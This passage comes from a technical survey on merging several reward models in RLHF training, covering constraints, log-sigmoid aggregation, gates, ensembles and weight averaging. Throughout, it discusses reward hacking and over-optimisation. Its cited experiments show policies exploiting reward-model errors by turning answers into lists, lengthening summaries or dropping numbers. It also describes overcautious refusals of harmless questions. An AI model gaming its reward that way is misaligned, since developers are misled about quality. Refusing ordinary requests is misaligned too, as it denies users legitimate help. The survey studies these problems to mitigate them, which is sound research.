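Switching also doesn't avoid the problem of comparing scores from different models. If an untagged prompt gets one unsafe response with a safety score of −2 before the sigmoid, and one safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of −3, the rule ranks the unsafe response higher. The comparison loss leaves each prompt's offset $C(x)$ free, so a cut-off of 0.15 could be strict on one topic and lenient on another.

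### Training under a constraint

Another option is to set a limit instead of an exchange rate. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harmfulness. They then looked for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le -d$$

The limit on cost sets a minimum level of harmlessness, and $d$ controls how strict it is. The limit is only meaningful if a cost of zero means the same thing on every prompt, which comparisons alone can't ensure. Annotators therefore also labelled each response safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. Extra terms in the cost model's loss push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

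During training, the policy maximises $r - \mu c$, a weighted sum whose weight, $\mu$, changes. The algorithm raises $\mu$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. In an idealised version of the problem with a KL penalty, fixing $\mu$ at its final value gives an ordinary weighted sum with the same best policy. The practical difference is that the developer specifies an acceptable level of harm and the algorithm finds the weight.

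Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more over-optimised one objective at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the constrained method. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses to their evaluation prompts that humans labelled harmful fell from 53 to 2.5 percent. That drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also used new preference data and the later rounds added new red-teaming prompts.

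The method's main weakness is that it limits only the average cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to stay within the limit, but reinforcement learning makes that hard to guarantee. An average cost of zero can come from nine responses at −1 and one at +9. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or with a constraint on the distribution of costs. The average also covers all prompts, so if many training prompts are attempts to elicit harm, $\mu$ rises for every prompt, and the person clearing out a medicine cabinet may get a refusal because of what other people asked.

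Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to prevent over-optimisation. They estimated the level of each score beyond which true quality declined, then trained a policy to reach those levels while staying as close as possible to the initial policy. The method beat a tuned weighted sum and was more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the levels 10 percent higher or lower gave worse results, as did ignoring the correlation between the two scores when setting them.

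The test was small and used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write lines of dialogue. The two rewards were automatic measures of wording and intent, and an average of other automatic measures stood in for true quality. Finding the right levels also requires some measurements of true quality, which are expensive when people make them.

### The log-sigmoid rule

Wang and colleagues started from a goal, which is that responses should be good on every property, and derived a formula from it. They choose a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$ for each prompt and define a response as good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference. The policy they aim for is the starting policy restricted to good responses. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's original probability by its probability of being good. An exponent controls the strength of the effect:

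$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\; p(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\lambda}$$

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the original probability by $\exp(u/\lambda)$, where $u$ is the reward. The two expressions match if

$$u(x,y) = \log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of beating the reference is the sigmoid of the score difference. The reward for a single property is therefore

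$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The offset $C(x)$ cancels. With several properties, the goal is a response that is good on all of them. If the judgements on different properties are independent once the prompt and response are given, the probability of passing all of them is the product of the separate probabilities $p_i$. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

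$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y_{\text{ref},i})\big) = \log \prod_i p_i$$

Adding the transformed scores therefore gives the log-probability that a response is good on every property. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses, here called balanced and lopsided.

| Response | Beats reference on A | Beats reference on B | Sum of raw scores | Sum of transformed scores | Good on both |
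|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | −0.21 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | −0.81 | 0.45 |

Measured from the reference, the two responses' raw scores have exactly the same sum, so reinforcement learning on that sum would leave their relative probability unchanged. With $\lambda = 1$, training on the transformed sum multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the other by 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8.

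The reason is the slope of the log-sigmoid, which is $1-p$. For the lopsided response, a small improvement on A raises the combined score by 0.55 per point, while the same improvement on B raises it by 0.01. The formula therefore mainly rewards improvement on whichever property a response is failing, and gives very little for improving properties where it already does well. This also limits the gain from pushing a high score higher. Going from a 99 percent to a 99.9 percent chance of beating the reference multiplies a response's relative probability by 10 under the raw score, but by only 1.01 under the transformed one.

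The rule has no weights, but the choice of reference affects the result much as weights would. In the medicine example, the developer could use the brief answer as the reference for both properties, or use it for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness. The table gives the resulting probability that each response is good on both properties.

| Response | Brief answer is both references | Refusal is the harmlessness reference |
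|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| Brief answer | **0.25** | 0.015 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | **0.050** |

A refusal sets such a high standard of harmlessness that, when it is the reference response, no other response has a fair chance of meeting it. The developer still has to decide how much harmlessness is enough.

### How the rule performed

The experiment Wang and colleagues published in 2024 used models that are very small by current standards. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model, based on Google's T5-base, on half of each HH-RLHF dataset. The policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2.

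The first experiments tested one objective at a time. The helpfulness reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of responses sampled from the starting policy, and the harmlessness reference was a stock refusal. At every KL distance, the policy trained on transformed scores beat the starting policy more often than the policy trained on raw scores did, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. It also wrote fewer lists and recommended professional help less often, both of which the small reward models scored too highly. Both parts of the transformation were necessary. In the helpfulness runs, subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, and taking the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score made the policy worse.

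For the combined test they lowered the references, because few responses could score highly on both properties. They used the median for both properties in best-of-n selection, and the 75th percentile for helpfulness in reinforcement learning. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums. A response counted as a win if the larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Its lead was already clear close to the starting policy, where there is little over-optimisation, which suggests that requiring both properties helped in itself. The lead grew much larger further from the starting policy.

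Two features of the test favoured the new rule. Success was defined as being good on both properties, which the rule optimises for but a weighted sum does not. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the small ones, so it could make the same mistakes.

A later test with a single reward model was less encouraging for the log-sigmoid. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with several transformations of the reward and measured how often its responses beat the starting policy's, adjusting for length. Training on raw scores collapsed, with a win rate of 0.1 percent. The log-sigmoid reached 48 percent, far better than raw scores but no improvement on the starting policy. The plain sigmoid of the centred score reached 71 percent.

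Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded to keep training stable, and the log-sigmoid has no lower bound. The plain sigmoid is bounded, but adding sigmoids from several components no longer requires a response to be good on all of them. A response with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05 would score 1.04 and beat one with 0.5 and 0.5, which would score 1.00, even though the first is only about a fifth as likely to be good on both.

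Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a transformation with a fixed threshold at zero, which doubles scores below zero and replaces a score $r$ above zero with $\ln(r+1)$. They applied it to the harmlessness score only, added the raw helpfulness score, and trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on HH-RLHF prompts. A policy trained on an equal-weight sum of the raw scores told a user who asked about hot dog toppings that it was not a doctor. The policy trained with the transformation beat that policy in 75 percent of the harmlessness comparisons that did not end in a tie, and in 52 percent of the helpfulness comparisons.

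Most of the benefit seems to come from the steeper penalty. Doubling only the negative scores gave win rates of 65 and 60 percent, which is nearly the same average. Using the logarithm without the steeper penalty made the policy so evasive that it won only 7 percent of the helpfulness comparisons.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues about thresholds, and consider a fixed one more principled and scalable than a separate reference for each prompt. The free offset $C(x)$ and Wang and colleagues' poor results without a reference score make the argument for prompt-specific references stronger. However, a fixed threshold may have worked only because trained offsets carry information.

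### What the log-sigmoid rule assumes

The derivation assumes that judgements on different properties are independent given the prompt and response. This assumption hardly matters in the example above. If 90 percent of annotators approve of the balanced response on each property, between 80 and 90 percent approve of it on both. For the lopsided response the range is 44 to 45 percent, so the balanced response ranks higher however the judgements are related. The assumption matters more when the responses are closer. For a response with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, the rule gives 0.36, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. When separate annotator pools judge the two properties, the data cannot narrow that range, because nobody judged both. A related problem is that adding a second safety model that nearly duplicates the first would double the influence of safety without adding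 information.

The rule also needs a reliable score for the reference. With one reward model, an error in that score cannot change which response best-of-n selects, because it shifts every candidate equally. With two, the error changes how much each model influences the selection. If the reference score is much too low, the log-sigmoid is close to zero for nearly every response, so that component stops affecting the selection. If it is much too high, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line and the component contributes roughly its raw score. In the helpfulness and combined runs, Wang and colleagues trained additional models to predict the mean and spread of the scores, then calculated the percentile by assuming a normal distribution, rather than scoring an actual reference response for each prompt. Those models can also fail on unfamiliar prompts.

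The most doubtful assumption is that every reward model is competent on every prompt. The log-sigmoid limits the harm from scores that are too high, which can add at most 0.69 relative to a tie with the reference response, but scores that are too low can subtract any amount. A centred score of −5, for example, subtracts 4.3. A harmlessness model that wrongly penalises answers to an innocent question about drugs could therefore give a good answer a low combined score almost regardless of the other models' scores.

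This assumption may not have held in Wang and colleagues' experiment. They ran reinforcement learning on the combined reward using only prompts from the helpfulness data, but the harmlessness model had been trained on red-teaming conversations. The larger reward model they used as a judge had the same gap in its training, so it was unlikely to reveal any resulting errors.

Better data can reduce the problem. Dai and colleagues trained both their models on the same prompts and responses, but with different labels. Meta made helpfulness data 10 percent of its safety model's training mixture, which improved accuracy, especially when both responses were safe.

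### Gates and vetoes

A developer can also switch off a component where its score has no useful meaning. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this in an image-generation system from October 2026. The system combines three scores. A Bradley-Terry model trained on about 5 million human votes measures general appeal. A vision-language model provides the other two by answering one checklist about whether the image contains what the user requested and another about whether it contains things the user would not want. The system normalises each score by its own standard deviation before adding them, as *GDPO* (2026) proposes, and gives all three equal weight.

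The third score suits some prompts better than others, because extra flowers are a fault in a minimalist design but may be welcome in an Impressionist landscape. A language model therefore labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the score counts only for strict prompts. This rule is a gate, meaning that it uses the prompt to decide which scores apply. Llama 2's safety tag is also a gate, but it replaces one score with another instead of removing one and keeping the rest. In both systems the developer defines the categories in advance, whereas a learned router is trained to choose which model to use.

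The system also has a veto against known tricks. When Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of an early policy, they found that it often added garbled text or drifted towards photorealism when the user had asked for another style. They built detectors for both. If $z$ is the normalised appeal score and $v$ is 1 when a relevant detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

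A detected fault cancels any positive appeal score and leaves a negative one unchanged. The formula gives no bonus for avoiding faults, so the policy cannot gain points merely by satisfying the detectors.

Ban and colleagues tested these choices on FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image model. They ran each test with their own appeal model and with PickScore, a public alternative. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original, as judged by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

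| Design choice | Own appeal model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted-content score on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Unwanted-content score on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The gate helped with both appeal models, and using the detectors as a veto worked much better than adding them to the sum. But the gated system's overall win rates were slightly higher without any detectors (64.2 and 58.1 percent) than with the veto. The two policies failed on different prompts, and averaging their weights raised the win rates to 66.0 and 62.6 percent. In blind human votes on the Arena leaderboard, the averaged model was rated 1202 and the original 1133. All the results come from a single random seed, and the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint using the same prompts they used to measure the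 reported win rates.

*VeriGate* (2026) offers some support from language models. Adding a verifier's verdict on the final answer to the reward for every reasoning step worked less well than using the verifier as a gate.

A gate depends on accurate labels. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand as strict or not, and their labels matched the classifier's 89.5 percent of the time. If a gate classified the medicine question as an ordinary household request, it would drop the harmlessness score, and the detailed answer would win. If it misclassified the question as an attempt to misuse drugs, it would keep the refusal's 4.0, and at equal weights the refusal would win again.

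## Ensembles that lower the score when reward models disagree

Unlike a gate, an ensemble does not require the developer to know in advance which component suits which prompt. Every member scores every response, and a merging rule lowers the combined score where the members disagree. The case for this assumes that every reward model makes some errors and that a policy in training will learn to exploit them. If the members make different errors, a response that exploits one model's error gets a high score from that model and ordinary scores from the others. A rule that gives little credit for contested scores removes most of the reward for the exploit, but it also lowers the score of some good responses that one member underrates.

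### Rewards as evidence about one goal

The idea comes partly from robotics, where engineers often write a reward function by hand as a set of weights on features, such as the distance from a person or a vase. Changing a weight to fix the robot's behaviour in one room often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. They treat each of these rewards, $\tilde\theta_i$, as evidence about a single true reward $\theta$. If $\xi_i$ is the behaviour that $\tilde\theta_i$ produces in environment $M_i$, they assume that

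$$P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(\xi_i;\theta)\big)$$

so a designer is more likely to write a reward whose behaviour is good by the true standard. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the designer is. Multiplying these likelihoods across environments, and by a prior, gives a probability distribution over the true reward. The robot then plans with the average of that distribution.

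This method treats a reward as evidence only about the environment the designer wrote it for. If a room has no vase, the weight that room's reward gives to vases doesn't affect the result. By contrast, current ensembles of reward models usually count every member equally on every prompt.

In user studies, 30 people designed rewards for navigating a grid and 60 for a simulated robot arm. Designing for one environment at a time took 51.4 percent less time on average than designing for all of them together. In new environments, the gap between the reward earned by the resulting plans and the best possible reward was 69.8 percent smaller. But Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired behaviour, so all the rewards described the same goal.

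*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) examines what happens when a source is wrong. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. One method infers her preferences from her words and another from her choices, so at least one is mistaken. If both are confident, every candidate reward is very unlikely according to one of them. The product of the likelihoods is then tiny for every reward, but normalising it can still produce a confident conclusion.

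For example, suppose two sources estimate a feature's weight as normal distributions, one centred on 0 and the other on 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their product is centred on 5, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The combined estimate is less uncertain than either source's, even though it lies five of their standard deviations from both. Its standard deviation would be the same if the two sources had agreed.

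Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that conflict should instead lead to a broader distribution. They describe an assistant that must book one of four flights for Alice. She has said she wants the shortest flight, which suggests a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings favour cheap flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

| Flight | Reward from her words | Reward from her bookings | Average | Minimum |
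|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −50 | −82 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−35** | **−47** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 | −56 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −50 | −82 |

Averaging the weights gives −5 per dollar and −5 per hour, which selects the $2, five-hour flight. Taking the lower of the two scores selects the same flight. Neither source ranks it first, and if Alice meant what she said, it is only the third best of the four. Any of the four could be right, since even the $6 flight is best for someone who values an hour at between $1.33 and $3. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to treat all four as possible and ask her.

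"Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources" lists four properties that a combined distribution over rewards should have, and compares several methods, including a new one called Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD). MIRD draws a random proportion, simulates behaviour in which that share of the runs follows one reward and the rest follow the other, and infers a single reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this many times gives a distribution over rewards. A variant, MIRD-IF, starts from every reward that can be made by taking each feature's weight from one source or the other.

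| Property | Weighted sum | Product of normal distributions | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes every mixture of the sources' feature weights | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Includes all intermediate trade-offs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps behaviour on which the sources agree | Partly | No | Yes | Weakly |
| Gives the two sources' behaviours similar weight | No | No | Yes | Yes |

MIRD guarantees that, in its training environment, optimizing any reward in its distribution earns at least as much true reward as optimizing the worse of the two original rewards.

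No method in the comparison has all four properties, and a cooking example shows why. An agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough that later becomes cake or toast. One source strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. The agent should make dough if it trusts the sources enough to rule out pasta, but it should leave the flour alone if each source might be wrong about its favourite. A method that relies more on what its sources have in common offers less protection against a mistake they share.

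Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested MIRD only in a small grid world, and drawing each sample from its distribution requires solving a separate inference problem. Language model developers use much simpler rules.

### Rules for merging scores

Suppose $k$ reward models give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$, with standard deviation $s$. The common merging rules are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the spread:

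$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda s$$

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) subtract $\lambda$ times the variance $s^2$ from the mean score in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, while Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) subtract one standard deviation in *Helping or Herding?*. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a $\lambda$ that suits one set of reward models may be far too strict for another set that scores on a larger scale. With two members, the mean minus one standard deviation equals the lower score.

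The rules respond differently to a single wrong score. Suppose four models give a response 1 point and a fifth wrongly gives it 11. The mean is 3, so the policy still gains from the error. The minimum is 1. The standard deviation is 4, so the mean minus one standard deviation is −1, lower than the 1 the response would get if all five models agreed. Under this rule, a higher score from one model can therefore lower the combined score. If the fifth model instead gives −9, the minimum falls to −9, so one model that underrates a response is enough to give it a low combined score. The median, another option that Eisenstein and colleagues tried, is 1 in both cases.

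In the medicine example, the cautious rules initially seem to work well:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean | Minimum | Minimum after adding 10 to harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 | −1.0 | **2.0** |
| Brief answer | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.85 | **0.5** | 1.2 |
| Refusal | −1.0 | 4.0 | **1.50** | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The minimum selects the brief answer, a reasonable compromise. But the comparisons do not determine each model's offset $C(x)$, and adding 10 to every harmlessness score makes helpfulness the lower score in every row. The detailed answer then wins, and the harmlessness model has no influence. The mean does not have this problem. To set the offsets, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. This works best when all the models are trained on the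 same comparisons, because their zeros are then set relative to the same responses.

### Ensembles trained on the same comparisons

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, and in one version of the data the researchers reversed a random 25 percent of the labels to imitate human inconsistency. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. Most tests used reward models with 44 million parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion.

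In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles improved final quality over the average single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the mean score still led to over-optimisation, unlike taking the minimum or penalising variance.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01, which caused no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and its final quality was much lower as a result. The variance between the models' scores during training helps to explain the difference. Optimising the mean led the policy towards responses on which the models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold under the mean, but only by about 20 percent when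 the reward included a variance penalty.

Four or five models were enough for most of the benefit, and many values of $\lambda$ worked. The gains added to those from using larger reward models or more data. However, randomly reversed labels are a favourable test for an ensemble, because the reversals reflect no consistent annotator standard that a model could learn, and the large reward model sets a single right answer.

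Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering the helpfulness prompts from Anthropic's dataset, and writing factually consistent news summaries.

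The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often chose different responses and so would steer a policy very differently. On summarisation, the largest models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of these models picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57 percent of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40 percent of the time if they did not.

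The researchers built each ensemble from five reward models with either different fine-tuning seeds or different pretraining seeds. The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected response above one from the starting policy.

| Reward used for selection, largest models | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
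| Separate fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Separate pretraining seeds, mean | **90.0%** | **81.6%** |
| Separate pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Separate pretraining seeds, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Separate pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Separate pretraining helped more than separate fine-tuning, and the plain mean did best, so most of the benefit came from having varied models, and penalising disagreement added nothing. This seems to differ from Coste and colleagues' results because their noisy labels and much larger pools of candidates gave the policy more errors to exploit. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation test with the smallest models, subtracting the standard deviation also helped slightly, raising the win rate from 72.1 to 73.1 percent. A penalty for disagreement is probably most useful when the members are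 weak or the optimisation is intense.

The ensembles helped more in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty, a helpfulness policy trained on a single reward model averaged −0.35 when scored by the larger reward model. Policies trained on an ensemble's mean score averaged 0.04 with the fine-tuning ensemble and 1.22 with the pretraining ensemble. Scoring by a prompted language model that was not trained on the preference data showed more over-optimisation than scoring by the larger reward model, so evaluations that use judges trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles probably overstate the ensembles' benefit.

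### Averaging the networks and weighting the penalty

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times the memory and computation of one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this cost by averaging the networks' weights instead of their scores. If $\phi_i$ denotes all the parameters of model $i$, the merged model has parameters

$$\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

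and scores each response once. It is surprising that this works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and averaging two networks trained from scratch usually gives a poor one. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to stay close enough together that the average is at least as accurate as the originals are on average.

Ramé and colleagues varied the order of the data, the learning rate and other training settings, and in some runs the starting checkpoint for fine-tuning. On summaries unlike the training data, averaging weights gave about the same accuracy as averaging scores, or slightly better. They explain the advantage by arguing that each network memorises wrong labels in its own way, so averaging the weights weakens the memorised errors and preserves what the networks learned in common. A policy trained with the merged model beat one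 trained with a single reward model 79.4 percent of the time. The language model that judged the policies had also labelled the training comparisons, so this result mainly shows that merging better recovers that model's preferences.

Weight averaging requires networks that share pretraining, so it can't use the variation in pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most valuable. It also produces a single score, which leaves no disagreement to penalise. If the networks were trained on different annotator pools, averaging might weaken real differences in standards just as it weakens memorised mistakes.

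A method from 2025 keeps the spread but uses it differently. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and found that they gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Rather than subtract the variance $\sigma^2$ from the score, they use it to set the price of changing the policy. The training objective for each response is

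$$\hat r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\hat r$ is the ensemble's mean score. The policy pays more for making a response likelier if the reward models disagree about it.

They trained 80 small policies based on GPT-2 with this objective and 80 with an ordinary penalty, and judged them with a reward model of 8 billion parameters. The share that ended up worse than the starting policy was 29 percent with the ordinary penalty and 5 percent with this objective. Average quality did not differ significantly, at 0.34 against 0.31. The objective therefore lowered the risk of a bad training run, which matters to a developer who can train only once.

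### Errors that every member shares

No rule for combining reward models can detect a mistake that all of them make. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes. In the helpfulness data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning with an ensemble of separately pretrained models, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter news summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

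The spread stayed small in these cases because the models extrapolated in the same direction. Ensembles tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training change the judgement. Strong optimisation can push a policy far beyond the training data, to responses that every model rates as clearly good. The spread between models is therefore a doubtful way to detect unfamiliar input.

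Building an ensemble from different developers' models helps less when the models share a bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When only the correct answer had this hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. An ensemble of the five would probably reward false confidence, with little disagreement among its members.

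They also tested what happened when the user suggested a wrong answer, using only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion. The models still favored the user's answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. These rates do not show how often all five models failed on the same question, so an ensemble might catch some of the errors.

The models did disagree about length. An older model scored long answers higher, while several newer ones penalised them so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A cautious rule could use this disagreement in an ensemble that combines old and new models. However, three of the five models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and Liu and colleagues had already found that most leading models shared a base model or much of their training data. Five leading models may therefore provide far fewer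 than five independent judgements.

Fein and colleagues correct biases without relying on disagreement between models. They collect pairs of responses that differ only in the suspect feature, such as hedging, and find the average difference between the reward model's internal states for the two. They then remove that direction from the internal states before the model computes its score. This reduced the length and hedging biases with little loss of general accuracy. It failed for the bias toward agreeing with users, because it made the model less likely to favor responses that agreed with a user even when the user was correct. The method also requires the developer to suspect the bias first, which an ensemble was supposed to make unnecessary.

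### What the spread measures

Within each of Coste and colleagues' and Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, all the models had the same target. When such models score a response differently, some must be wrong. Their disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, and more data would bring their scores closer together. Reward models trained on different annotator pools can disagree and all be right. In the medicine example, the helpfulness model's −1.0 for the refusal and the harmlessness model's 4.0 may both accurately predict what their own annotators would choose. More data would then make each score more precise without bringing the two closer together.

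A single figure for the spread mixes the two. If a developer trains several seeds for each pool, the variance of all the scores splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{seed}}(r)\big]}_{\text{within pools}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{pool}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{seed}}[r]\big)}_{\text{between pools}}$$

Suppose three helpfulness models score the refusal at −1.1, −1.0 and −0.9, and three harmlessness models score it at 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. The standard deviation of the six scores is 2.5, and almost all of it comes from the difference between the pools. Six models from one pool could have the same standard deviation because they had seen too few similar prompts. A penalty based on the total standard deviation would be the same in both cases. Developers usually train only one component reward model per pool, so they cannot tell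 whether a disagreement comes from a difference between the pools or from too few similar prompts in training.

Penalising a difference between confident pools can favour the worse response. Suppose that, in the college example, one reward model per group reproduced that group's values exactly. Mentioning the grant would score 0 for the high-income group and 10 for the low-income group, while the other advice would score 1 and 0. The mean would favour the grant by 5 to 0.5. But the grant's variance is 25, against 0.25 for the other advice, so subtracting half the variance gives −7.5 for the grant and about 0.4 for the other advice. The penalty rejects the better response because one group needs it so much. Taking the minimum would not separate the two responses, since both would score 0.

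Sometimes a conflict between pools is a good reason for caution. If a response scores 4 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, most developers would want the policy to avoid it. But a response with those scores reversed has the same spread and is merely useless. The spread doesn't show which pool's model gave the low score or how serious the problem is.

Banerjee and colleagues explicitly mix the two kinds of disagreement. They attribute variance in scores to limited data, to randomness in training and, where people give scores directly, to differences of opinion. In some of their experiments, they asked a language model to represent a diverse population and return a range of scores, wider where people would disagree more. They used the width of this range to set the same variance penalty and defined the true reward as the midpoint of the range, which assumes that the middle score is right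 when people disagree.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, separate disagreement among users from uncertainty about the reward model, and aim at the former. Their method chooses among finished responses, without any retraining. It ranks each one by

$$V_\beta(y) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R(y)}\big]$$

where $R(y)$ is the satisfaction of a randomly chosen user. With $\beta$ near zero this is the mean, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the minimum. Suppose everyone rates one response 7, while half the users rate another 10 and half rate it 5. The divisive response has the higher mean, 7.5. Its value is 7.19 when $\beta$ is 0.1, so it still wins, but only 5.69 when $\beta$ is 1. The choice of $\beta$ is therefore a decision about how much one group's gain can make up for another's disappointment. Zou and colleagues use the same formula a second time to merge scores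 from several reward models, after putting them on a common scale for each prompt.

Ratings from many people are rarely available when a chatbot has to answer. DARC therefore rewords each response several times and measures how much a reward model's score changes. Across prompts, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with disagreement among human raters, but the correlation fell to 0.41 after the researchers controlled for average score and length. The measure is useful for flagging contentious prompts, but it directly measures a reward model's instability, not human disagreement.

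One version of DARC finds the responses whose value is close to the best, then chooses the one with the least disagreement. In a human evaluation, its choices received an average rating of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for choosing the response with the highest estimated mean. On the worst tenth of prompts, the average rose from 6.73 to 7.62. The gain was about 1.0 point on the prompts where people disagreed most and 0.1 where they disagreed least. The higher average suggests that the method also avoided responses whose quality the scorer had overestimated, because a cautious rule would be expected to give up some average satisfaction for agreement if the spread reflected only differences in taste.

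Training several seeds per pool would help a developer tell error from a difference in standards, but not conclusively. All the harmlessness models in the medicine example would have the same gap in their training data, so they could all score the refusal at about 4.0, with little spread within the pool, whether or not their annotators would prefer it.

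## Choosing one reward model for each prompt

An ensemble uses every member's score on every prompt, even where some members are inaccurate. For example, if one reward model scores the right answer to maths prompts above the wrong one by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, it ranks them correctly 98 percent of the time. Suppose three other models have an average gap of zero, with the same standard deviation and independent errors. Adding the four models' scores leaves the average gap at 2 but doubles its standard deviation, so accuracy falls to 84 percent. If all four were as good as the first, adding their scores would raise accuracy above 99.9 percent. The case for routing, which means choosing one model and ignoring the rest, therefore depends on how unequal the models are. Routing also takes less compute, because a router calls one reward model per judgement and an ensemble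 calls all of them.

Llama 2's safety tag is a hand-written router, but developers can also train one.

### How unequal reward models are
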